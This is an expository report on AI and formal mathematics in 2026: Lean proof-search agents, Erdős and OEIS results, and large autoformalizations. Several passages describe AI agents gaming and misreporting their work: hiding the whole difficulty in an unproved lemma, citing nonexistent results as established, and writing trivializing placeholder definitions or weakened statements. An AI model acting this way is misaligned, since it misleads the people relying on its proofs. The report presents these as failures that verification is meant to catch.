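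OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 one of its executives had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found solutions already in the literature. Shein (2026) recalls in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, called that announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". This time Bloom contributed to the companion paper. Asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry, he gave "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory had much more to offer the subject than they had suspected.

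The announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection that the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* repeats Tao's complaint that companies publicize successes and not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. The omission doesn't weaken the proof, but one solved problem isn't enough to judge how reliably the model solves problems of this kind.

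### Why prose came out ahead

The most common explanation for the success of general models is that they could learn from far more material than the small formal libraries contain. Results from 2026 show the benefit of this broad training. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture needed tools from a branch of number theory that geometers rarely use, and a formal prover would also have needed those tools defined in Lean. In First Proof, too, models did best on problems that resembled something in the literature.

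Prose also lets a model skip routine steps. It can write "by symmetry" and go on to the difficult part, whereas a Lean proof would need an argument or a suitable tactic for the symmetry step. It can also sketch a plan before working out the details, and drop the plan without losing much work. The referees' comments weaken this explanation, because they show that the models often skipped steps they should have justified. The freedom to skip steps may have helped the models more in searching for a proof than in writing it up.

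General methods are also useful in many subjects. The Decoder reports that the reinforcement learning behind the Olympiad gold also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. Brown and Wei had both worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown said that such specialized projects took years and produced systems that could do only one thing. For the Olympiad, they chose methods that OpenAI could use elsewhere. Wei thought informal reasoning could address much more of the world than could be formalized. A company with this view has good reason to put most of its money into general models, and formal provers then fall behind partly because they get less computing power.

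Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and doing so would be hard. A fair test would have to give a formal prover and a general model the same amount of computing, and the companies don't publish enough figures for even a rough comparison.

Formal systems also improved. Aristotle's gold-level score put the two approaches about level at the 2025 Olympiad. The difference is clearer in research. One day after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent working in Lean had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. This was a real advance, but none of the nine results drew as much attention as the unit distance result.

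Since then the two kinds of system have become harder to tell apart, because general models now write Lean well. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a harness that has a general model fill the gaps in Lean proofs, with no extra training. The harness proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems like those in doctoral qualifying exams. Like Eureka's near-perfect score on PutnamBench, this suggests that skill in informal reasoning carries over to formal proofs. Part of general models' lead over specialized provers is therefore in formal proof itself. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether informal reasoning had surpassed formal verification, Brown rejected the idea and said that a general model combined with a formal system could be better than either.

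### What the laboratories have disclosed about Lean rewards

General models could still have gained some of their skill from Lean if developers rewarded them for Lean proofs during training. Google DeepMind has published how it did this for AlphaProof, but that was a specialized system. OpenAI has said less about its general models. Its Olympiad team chose to work in natural language, so Lean rewards probably didn't drive the final two months of work, but they could have been used earlier to train the model that the team started from.

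The company's 2026 statements leave the same question open. In February the OpenAI researcher James Lee said that more rigorous thinking was a main aim for the model then in training, but he did not say how the company rewarded rigour. According to the May announcement, the model was not trained specifically for mathematics, but a general training programme could still include Lean proofs among many other tasks. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, which shows how it reached the proof but not how it learned to reason that way.

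Later releases have not settled the matter. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the results came with the prompts used. First Proof publishes far more, including the harnesses' code, the logs and the costs. But the entrants built on commercial models access those models over the internet, so even these records don't show which rewards were used to train the models.

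## Can searching directly for Lean proofs settle open problems?

A model can use Lean while it works on a problem, however it was trained. If it writes the proof in Lean from the start, the checker exposes mistakes during the search, and experts only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Such searches have settled open problems, though mostly little-known ones. In May 2026, Chaudhuri's team at Google DeepMind reported solving 2.5% of a collection of Erdős problems and 8.9% of a collection of conjectures about integer sequences. By August, a newer model had solved 30% of the same conjectures with simpler software.

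DeepMind's agents had to find their own arguments, whereas in January Aristotle had started from informal arguments by GPT-5.2 Pro. One of GPT-5.2 Pro's arguments led to a solution of problem 728, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously.

### How the search works

The simplest version is the basic agent that Chaudhuri's team built. It starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model leaves a comment in the file about what it has learned, and a new session continues from there. When no gaps remain, a separate program checks the finished proof.

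Checking proofs in Lean takes little of the running time. Ganguly and colleagues found that in Eureka, the service that nearly completed PutnamBench, generating text with the model took 86% of the time and Lean's checking took 9%.

Developers have refined this loop in several ways. The easiest is to run many copies at once and stop when one succeeds. Another is to split the theorem into lemmas and prove them separately, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does. If the system stores every lemma it proves, it can reuse them in a later plan even if the original plan fails. Many systems also include a search engine for Mathlib, because models often get the name or exact form of a theorem wrong.

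In DeepMind's full agent, copies of the model share a database of unfinished proofs, and each copy picks one to improve. Lean can't be used to judge which unfinished proofs are more promising, so a cheaper model ranks them, seven at a time, by how plausible, clear and original they look. The agent converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It usually picks a highly rated proof, but it gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It can also pass a small goal to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or neither.

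### The Erdős problems and the integer sequences

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes an open collection of Lean statements that includes some of them. In early February 2026 the collection had 353 statements of open Erdős problems, and Chaudhuri's team ran the full agent on all of them. The team therefore couldn't favour problems that suited its agent, although volunteers had probably formalised the problems that were easiest to state in Lean first.

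The other collection came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors often add conjectures to an entry. Gemini started with 2,649 open conjectures and selected 500 that seemed interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492.

To test each translation, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first terms. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, ..., n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 these are {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, so the third term has to be 5. A definition that passes could still give wrong later terms, but the test would expose many simple mistakes.

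The agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures (8.9%). The nine are separate Lean statements from seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, and one of these is a generalization that Erdős did not pose. The oldest two, both from problem 12, had been open for 56 years, and mathematicians had proved several partial results on them.

Some of the nine solutions were close to known work. After the team posted its solutions to problem 12, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered the questions. The answer to problem 846 follows from an argument that three other mathematicians had already published, and an internal OpenAI model found it independently. The solutions are still correct, and mathematicians had listed the problems as open, but a problem can stay open because few people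 have tried it.

### A search in detail

In Problem 125, set A contains the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and set B contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether, for all large N, at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N can be written as a member of A plus a member of B.

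In a session that Chaudhuri's team published, the model guessed that the answer was no and divided the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them within ten minutes but failed on the last one, which contained most of the difficulty. The model wrote in its notes that this lemma was "too monolithic" and divided it into simpler ones. One required finding a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are almost equal, and another required showing that the sums leave gaps at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

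The argument is short enough to outline. Suppose 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are both close to some number M, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are. Cut the last k base-3 digits off a member of A, and the last m base-4 digits off a member of B. The pieces cut off contain only the digits 0 and 1, so they are at most about M/2 and M/3. The sum of the two original numbers is therefore roughly

M·y + r, with r at most about M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6,

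where y is itself the sum of a member of A and a member of B.

We now divide the whole numbers into blocks of length M. The sums miss about the last sixth of every block, and they miss the whole block if its number y is not such a sum. Going from the numbers up to N to the numbers up to M·N therefore multiplies the share of sums by about 5/6. The powers of 3 and 4 have to match more closely as N grows, but close enough matches always exist. We can therefore repeat the step indefinitely, bringing the share as close to zero as we like at larger and larger values of N.

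### Cost and the basic agent

Solving one of the Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars. As Chaudhuri's team acknowledges, that figure excludes the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, because the agent kept going for up to 3,000 sessions.

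The team then tested simpler agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent, which lacked AlphaProof and the shared database, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other problems in the main comparison. The team had built the more elaborate agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when it was planning the study. It attributes the basic agent's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback.

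The team ran the basic agent only on the nine problems, chosen because the full agent had solved them, so this comparison doesn't give the basic agent's success rate on the whole collection. The basic agent might have solved a few of the other 344, or its overall results might have been less reliable than the full agent's.

### Failures and misstated problems

Chaudhuri's team also examined the best unfinished proofs for a sample of the unsolved problems. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was only a slight rewording of the theorem, even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and claimed it was an established result, when no such result existed. Models writing in English made similar mistakes in First Proof, but in Lean neither mistake can produce a finished proof.

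A problem can also look solved because its Lean statement is wrong. This happened at first with two of the nine Erdős problems, 125 and 741(i). Both used the word "density", and the Lean versions used a stricter sense of it than Erdős probably intended. After the agent's proofs exposed the ambiguity, the team corrected the statements, and the agent solved those too. Similarly, the agent solved problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. The team numerically found a likely counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it was one.

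The published totals include only problems whose statements passed a human check. Before that check, false successes are common. Firsching and colleagues have fixed 291 misstatements in the Formal Conjectures collection. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the collection's entries, and people who inspect the results mainly find errors in the statements.

The agent also solved some problems that mathematicians had chosen for it. In algebraic geometry, it settled two of four open questions, one of which had been well known for about fifteen years. In optimization, Chaudhuri's team let it change not only the proof but also part of the theorem, an algorithm's schedule of step sizes. The agent found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster than anyone had shown before. Searching in Lean can therefore help formulate a theorem as well as prove one that somebody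 has already written down.

### LEAP and the minimal agent

Two other systems help show which parts of the loop matter. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around stored lemmas. The agent first writes an informal argument for a goal, translates it into Lean, and repairs it using the error messages. If that fails, it proposes lemmas from which the goal would follow. The lemmas go into a shared graph, so the agent has to prove each one only once, even if two plans need it.

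LEAP uses Gemini 3.1 Pro with no extra training. It proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within two runs. Without LEAP, the same model solved none of them in 128 single attempts per problem. Kung and colleagues also tested LEAP on 60 Olympiad-style problems that people had written in Lean. Gemini alone succeeded in about 2% of single attempts, and it solved 7 of the 60 problems when given 128 attempts at each. LEAP solved 42 (70%), including every problem in algebra and number theory. The 18 it failed to solve were all in geometry and combinatorics.

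LEAP later proved all nine of the Erdős problems from the DeepMind study, again without being given a proof or searching the web. It had an advantage because the nine had already been picked out of 353 problems as solvable. But the result confirms that a general model can solve them in Lean without AlphaProof.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, February 2026) presents an agent at the other extreme, with no database of drafts and no tree of subgoals. A model proposes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and a second model call checks for cheating. The agent then writes short notes for the next attempt. It can also search Mathlib or the web.

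With Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds, this minimal agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench. Hilbert, a more complex system that repeatedly breaks theorems into parts, solved only slightly more, 55.9%, but processed about 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for the minimal agent. Across several benchmarks, the minimal agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures. The specially trained Seed-Prover 1.5 had already solved 87.9% of PutnamBench.

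Requena and colleagues tested the agent on 100 of the problems, adding its parts one at a time. Returning Lean's errors to the model gave the largest improvement, followed by adding a memory of earlier attempts. The search tools gave a small improvement. The agent proved 7% more theorems and cost 20% less when the model kept its own notes than when it was shown its last five attempts.

### Lean's feedback or the model?

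Several groups have tested the same model with and without Lean's feedback. The first three rows of the table come from Firsching and colleagues, who used 100 statements. Half were research problems that had already been solved, and most of the rest were easier. The last two rows come from Kung and colleagues and cover the 30 easier problems in their Olympiad set. Their models had 128 separate attempts without feedback, but only one attempt and up to 20 repairs with it.

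| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 37% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10% | 7% |

The general models gained a great deal from feedback, but Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specially for Lean, gained nothing. An error message helps only if the model can understand it and revise its plan. Requena and colleagues found that general models also differ in how much they gain. Without feedback, the Claude and Gemini models they tried all solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. With the full agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models, partly because the Gemini models kept trying to load files that didn't exist or came from older versions of Lean. These attempts caused 56% of the errors for one Gemini model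 and 33% for the other.

The model matters even more for open problems. When Chaudhuri's team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic agent with either of two smaller Gemini models, the agent solved none of the nine Erdős problems in 100 attempts at each, even though it had the same feedback from Lean. AlphaProof, which uses Lean at every step of its search, also solved none when it worked alone.

A strong model without feedback does badly in Lean, and so does a weak model with feedback. It therefore makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the success to Lean and the rest to the model. The design of the agent can matter too. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both, LEAP solved 42 of the 60 Olympiad problems and Numina-Lean-Agent solved 20. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 36 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model, so changing the model added 16 solved problems, compared with 22 from changing the agent. Kung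 and colleagues found that sharing lemmas between plans raised LEAP's total from 34 to 42.

These experiments probably overstate how much Lean helps with the mathematics. Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini a correct proof in English and asked for a Lean version in a single attempt. In 128 such attempts, it solved no more problems than it had without the proof, so the main difficulty was writing valid Lean. Much of the benefit of feedback may therefore come from fixing problems that a model working in English wouldn't have. Feedback can also help with the mathematics by revealing that a lemma is false or a case is missing, but the success rates don't separate the two effects.

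The tests in the table also used problems with known solutions. A better test for research would have one model attempt the same open problems in English and in Lean, with the same budget for each. OpenAI's independent solution to problem 846 suggests that searching in Lean may not be the only way to reach these results.

### Later models on the same problems

The DeepMind success rates were out of date within months. In August 2026, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026) tested general models on the same 492 conjectures. The agent was a simple loop with access to a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a spending limit of $50. Adamczewski also ran some models on a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200.

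| Model | All 492, limit $50 | Sample of 100, limit $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as DeepMind's full agent. Each cost an average of $10, about the same as DeepMind's. If the 345 conjectures it failed to settle had each used up their $50, the cost per success, including failures, would have been about $127.

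Adamczewski takes the comparison as a sign that simple tools may work better than an elaborate search procedure. But his models were also newer than the one DeepMind used, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. His other experiments are more informative because they kept the models the same. Neither an agent with helpers, a permanent memory and a to-do list nor one with access to 476,000 mathematical papers did better than the simple agent. Better models therefore seem to explain more of the improvement than simpler software does. A tenfold increase in spending also added roughly ten percentage points.

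Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of them, and almost half concern sequences whose entries list no references. Some of the Lean statements may also be wrong, because Adamczewski did not check them again. When he rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a different program, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because of defects in five of the formal statements. The success rates are better for comparing models than for judging how much important mathematics a model can do.

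Firsching and colleagues keep a fixed list of 100 open problems from their collection, covering a wider range of sources. In their first runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and DeepMind's full agent solved none of them on modest budgets. Firsching and colleagues have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from a newly solved conjecture, and three had already been solved in the literature. The total includes work by people as well as AI systems, so it is not a success rate for any one model.

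## How did translating written proofs into Lean become cheap?

An agent working on an open problem has to find a proof and write it in Lean. If the proof has already been published, the agent only has to translate it, and in 2026 this became cheap enough for individual mathematicians. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalized seven pieces of research in two to three weeks. One was his own 145-page paper, which took about 36 hours. As recently as April, he had not expected to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year.

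### From a paper to a Lean file

Autoformalization of a long proof usually goes through five steps:

1. Read the written proof and list its definitions, lemmas and theorems, noting which depend on which.
2. Translate the definitions and statements into Lean, with "sorry" in place of every proof.
3. Prove the lemmas, often with many agents working in parallel.
4. Compile, read the error messages and repair what failed. If a lemma turns out to be false, correct its statement and everything that uses it.
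5. Put the pieces together and check that no "sorry" remains.

Take the earlier example that 3 is the only prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. After step 2, the file might look like this, where ∣ means "divides" and ¬ means "not":

```
theorem three_dvd (p : ℕ) (h : ¬ 3 ∣ p) : 3 ∣ p^2 + 2 := by
  sorry

theorem not_prime (m : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ m) (hm : 3 < m) : ¬ m.Prime := by
  sorry

theorem only_three (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (hq : (p^2 + 2).Prime) : p = 3 := by
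  sorry
```

Three agents can now work at once, because the proof of only_three can cite the other two statements before they are proved. But if the model had left out the assumption that 3 does not divide p, three_dvd would be false, since 3² + 2 = 11, which is not divisible by 3. The agent working on it would never succeed, and somebody would have to notice this and go back to step 2.

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, divided the work among different agents. Sketcher agents wrote the statements for a chapter, prover agents filled in the proofs, and reviewer agents approved each change or sent it back. One reviewer compared the statements with the book and another judged the quality of the code. The team had first tried a simpler design, in which a single agent wrote all the statements and supervised one prover for each. That design worked for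 short papers and single chapters, but a whole book was too much for one agent to keep track of.

Armstrong has a cheap model write most of the Lean code. It gets about 80% of the code right, and stronger models fix the rest. Once the most important statements are in Lean, he freezes them so that an agent can't make a proof easier by changing the statement.

The work on each lemma resembles the search loops that solved the Erdős problems. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes formalizing a paper on computer arithmetic. The agent tended to write a whole proof with mistakes in it, read the errors, and fix them one at a time.

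### Why statements are harder to check than proofs

Lean rejects wrong proofs, but it doesn't check whether a statement means what the paper's author meant. Suppose an agent working on a topology textbook has trouble defining compactness and writes a temporary definition under which every space is compact. Every theorem that concludes that some space is compact then has a one-line proof that Lean accepts. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) found that his agent sometimes wrote such placeholders, or stated a special case instead of the general theorem. He saw a danger that the model would later treat the simplified version as the real one.

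A mistake that makes a formal statement false usually gets noticed because nobody can prove the statement, but one that makes it too weak can go unnoticed because it only makes the proof easier. So people still have to read the definitions and the main theorem, even if they skip the proof. These are usually much shorter than the proof, although in a large formalization the definitions alone can run to thousands of lines.

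In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised by asking a language model for two translations of the same theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and trying to spot it. Some systems help people check translations. For example, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes MerLean, which translates finished Lean code back into English so that a person can compare it with the original.

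### What the large formalizations cost

Until recently, people translated written proofs into formal proofs entirely by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, ran from December 2020 to July 2022. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) lists its contributors, of whom there were at least 20.

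The prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow, was formalized while translation into Lean was getting easier. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, volunteers had been formalizing it bit by bit on weekends. In June 2025, participants in a workshop for 57 young researchers finished in five eight-hour days. That September, the company Math Inc. had an AI system formalize the theorem, but Hales notes that people had to give it more guidance whenever it got stuck.

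By January 2026 one person could run a large formalization project with very little supervision of the AI agent doing the work. Urban had ChatGPT's coding agent formalize Munkres's topology textbook in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent it the same short prompt, telling it to reread a file of rules and keep working. Urban estimates this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times. In two weeks the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100 in subscription fees. Few people have written anything in Megalodon, so the agent can't have relied much on code it had seen in training.

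Two larger projects followed in March. Math Inc. formalized the proof that a certain arrangement of balls in 24 dimensions is the densest possible. The formal proof was about 500,000 lines long, later shortened to about 200,000. Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used 30,000 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, to formalize an algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages within a week. This cost about $100,000, or $200 a page, and they estimate that human experts would have cost at least as much.

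The Meta project produced about as many lines as Urban's but cost a thousand times as much, partly because Urban paid a flat subscription fee, while Gloeckle and colleagues counted the cost of the model's work. They also paid for agents to review each other's changes, and they finished their book, while Urban's project was still under way. In May, a group at Meta went on to formalize a large part of 26 textbooks in a project called ATLAS, producing a library of about 500,000 lines.

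### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and depends on decades of earlier research, most of which was missing from Mathlib. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized the proof and the research it depends on in 11 days in August 2026. They produced about six billion tokens of output, including 13 million lines of Lean.

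The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps all the statements in one shared graph. They could see from the graph which statements still needed proofs, and could search English descriptions for results to reuse.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Before an agent started on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. The agents adapted 106 files from two existing projects. They badly overestimated how long the work would take. On the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the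 proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

Anthropic does not give a price, but at an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output alone would have cost $150,000. Kevin Buzzard had received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize the theorem by hand, and his project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s (Asher, 2026, *Formalize everything, now!*). Buzzard is continuing anyway, with a more modern proof.

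Smaller projects don't need a laboratory's budget. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The proof that the known list of them is complete is probably the longest people have written, at about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. In October, Axiom announced a Lean version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was 43.1 million lines long.

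This involved more than translation, because the published proof had mistakes. Most were minor, but Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, which a system that could only rewrite each sentence in Lean could not have done.

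The table compares projects for which all the figures are known. The number of people is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't show how many hours each of them worked.

| Project in 2026 | People | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of a topology textbook (January) | 1 | 2 weeks | 130,000 |
| Combinatorics textbook (March) | 7 authors | 1 week | 130,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | a small team | 11 days | 13 million |
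| Classification of finite simple groups (October) | 31 named contributors | 24 days | 43.1 million |

### Why lines are a poor measure of work

The number of lines in the largest projects grew more than 300-fold between January and October, but this doesn't mean the agents did 300 times as much mathematics. Math Inc. could remove three-fifths of its sphere-packing code and still prove the theorem. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are boilerplate generated by a program.

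The amount of code needed also depends on the proof assistant. Urban's project had reached 160,000 lines by early January without finishing the topology textbook. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers all 39 sections of the same book in 85,472 lines. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool that calls automated theorem provers to fill in routine steps, so the agent has less to write.

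The length of a formalization often depends most on how much background it includes. Asher gives the example of two formalizations of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, both containing the same new idea. The one that assumed two known results from number theory took about 33,000 lines, while the one that proved everything from Lean's axioms took 1.2 million.

A better measure is how much of the source a project covers, and at what cost. Before starting, Gloeckle and colleagues chose the book's main definitions and theorems as targets, to avoid "mistak[ing] activity for achievement". The agents formalized all 340 targets at about $300 each.

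### A mathematician checking his own papers

Mathematicians might want to use Lean to check their next paper, even though most don't want to formalize a famous theorem. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he started formalizing his own papers. He attended about ten hours of Lean classes in the autumn of 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student. The following February, his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont suggested that language models might now be able to formalize papers, and within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers. More than a dozen people in his research community have since done the same.

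Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is still in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has verified one part, he and his co-authors can take more risks with the others. For a quick check, he lets the model write nearly everything. When he wants to understand how a proof or a field fits together, he guides the definitions and statements himself.

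Translating a proof at first required special workflows, but the guide by Liehr and colleagues now offers a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own results and Mathlib. Armstrong recommends a $200-a-month subscription and has several. These accounts come from enthusiasts who succeeded, so they don't show how often other mathematicians try and give up. But they show that someone with little programming experience can now check a research paper in Lean, which a year earlier would have taken an expert months or years.

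### Does cheap translation restore the original argument?

Szegedy's plan to have a system practise on the translated literature needed far more formal mathematics than people could write by hand, an obstacle that has now mostly gone. At the pace of the Kepler project, the 43.1 million lines of the classification would have taken about 1,700 work-years.

General reasoning models made it cheap to translate whole proofs, but they were already good at mathematics by then, so cheap translation can't have started their progress. It could still speed up further progress.

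There is good evidence that translated *statements* are useful in training. AlphaProof trained on 80 million of them, and Gloeckle and colleagues credit early translation models with creating the basic datasets for formal mathematics. *Lean-GAP* (2026) adds exercises from a widely used graduate algebra textbook. A checker can also help train the translator. *Beyond the Library* describes a method in which Lean's feedback on each step of a translation improved accuracy with less data than ordinary training on examples.

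Translations of whole proofs could supply much more. The Fermat project contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 small supporting lemmas, from trivial ones to some of the deepest results in number theory. A developer could hide the proofs, ask a model to find them again, and have Lean check the attempts. This would come close to Szegedy's plan and provide the graded supply of problems that early provers lacked. However, a general model was probably trained on the original papers, so it may recall a proof instead of working it out. The model that wrote the Lean proofs would also learn little from imitating them, though a smaller model might benefit.

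Another possibility is to let a model write its proofs in English, as models tend to do, and use Lean to check a translation. This would replace the unreliable grader with an exact check, provided that the translation is faithful. Translation is now cheap enough for certifying a proof, but still too expensive for a training reward. With 32 attempts at each of 10,000 theorems, and $300 to translate each attempt, one round of training would cost $96 million. At $0.17 an attempt, which Eureka spent on a typical Putnam problem, it would cost about $54,000.

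The amount of formal text also remains small. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* added a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in 16 million lines. With Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, the total is about 72 million lines, nearly 30 times the size of Mathlib. If a line averages 15 tokens, that is about a billion tokens, while general models train on trillions. These projects show only that the translation is possible. A direct test of whether the libraries improve models would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with them and one without, and compare them on new problems.

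### Plans to formalize everything

The most ambitious plan is the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman launched in September 2026 to translate "all known math into formal code". Asher reports Lichtman's estimate that this would take about 10 billion lines. At Axiom's rate of 1.8 million lines a day, one team would need about 15 years, and ten teams would need a year and a half. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to do it within five years. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes a narrower plan, the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of a leading journal in Lean without proving them. Those statements could serve directly as practice problems.

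In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argue for slowing down. They support formalizing the literature but think doing it badly would be worse than not doing it. They cite a team that was already formalizing sphere packing in 8 dimensions when Math Inc. produced its own version. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem.

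Messy code can still be useful for training, because a correct proof of an awkward statement is a valid example, and AlphaProof learned even from mistranslated problems. But a model that uses Lean to work on a new problem needs general theorems it can find and cite. Much of the Fermat code covers only the special cases that Wiles's argument requires, and the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Axiom designed its Stacks library for reuse, and AI agents write and review the Tau Ceti library, following plans that people have checked.

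## What did Lean contribute to the largest AI results of 2026?

Easier translation into Lean also changed how AI companies announced their results. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive presented solutions to ten Erdős problems as new, when GPT-5 had found them in the existing literature. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most important proofs with Lean files that anyone could run.

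A Lean file would not have prevented the 2025 mistake, because Lean's kernel would have accepted the printed solutions if they were correct. The executive mistook them for new solutions, and only a literature search can show whether a solution is new. For the 2026 results, only the published accounts can show where each idea came from and whether Lean helped anyone find it.

### Ten proofs in August

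On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, in fields from sphere packing to cryptography. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, had found the arguments.

One of the ten results answers a question Erdős asked about colouring. If every two points in a set are joined by a line in one of k colours, how many points can the set have before some triangle must have three sides of the same colour? The limit is five points with two colours and sixteen with three.

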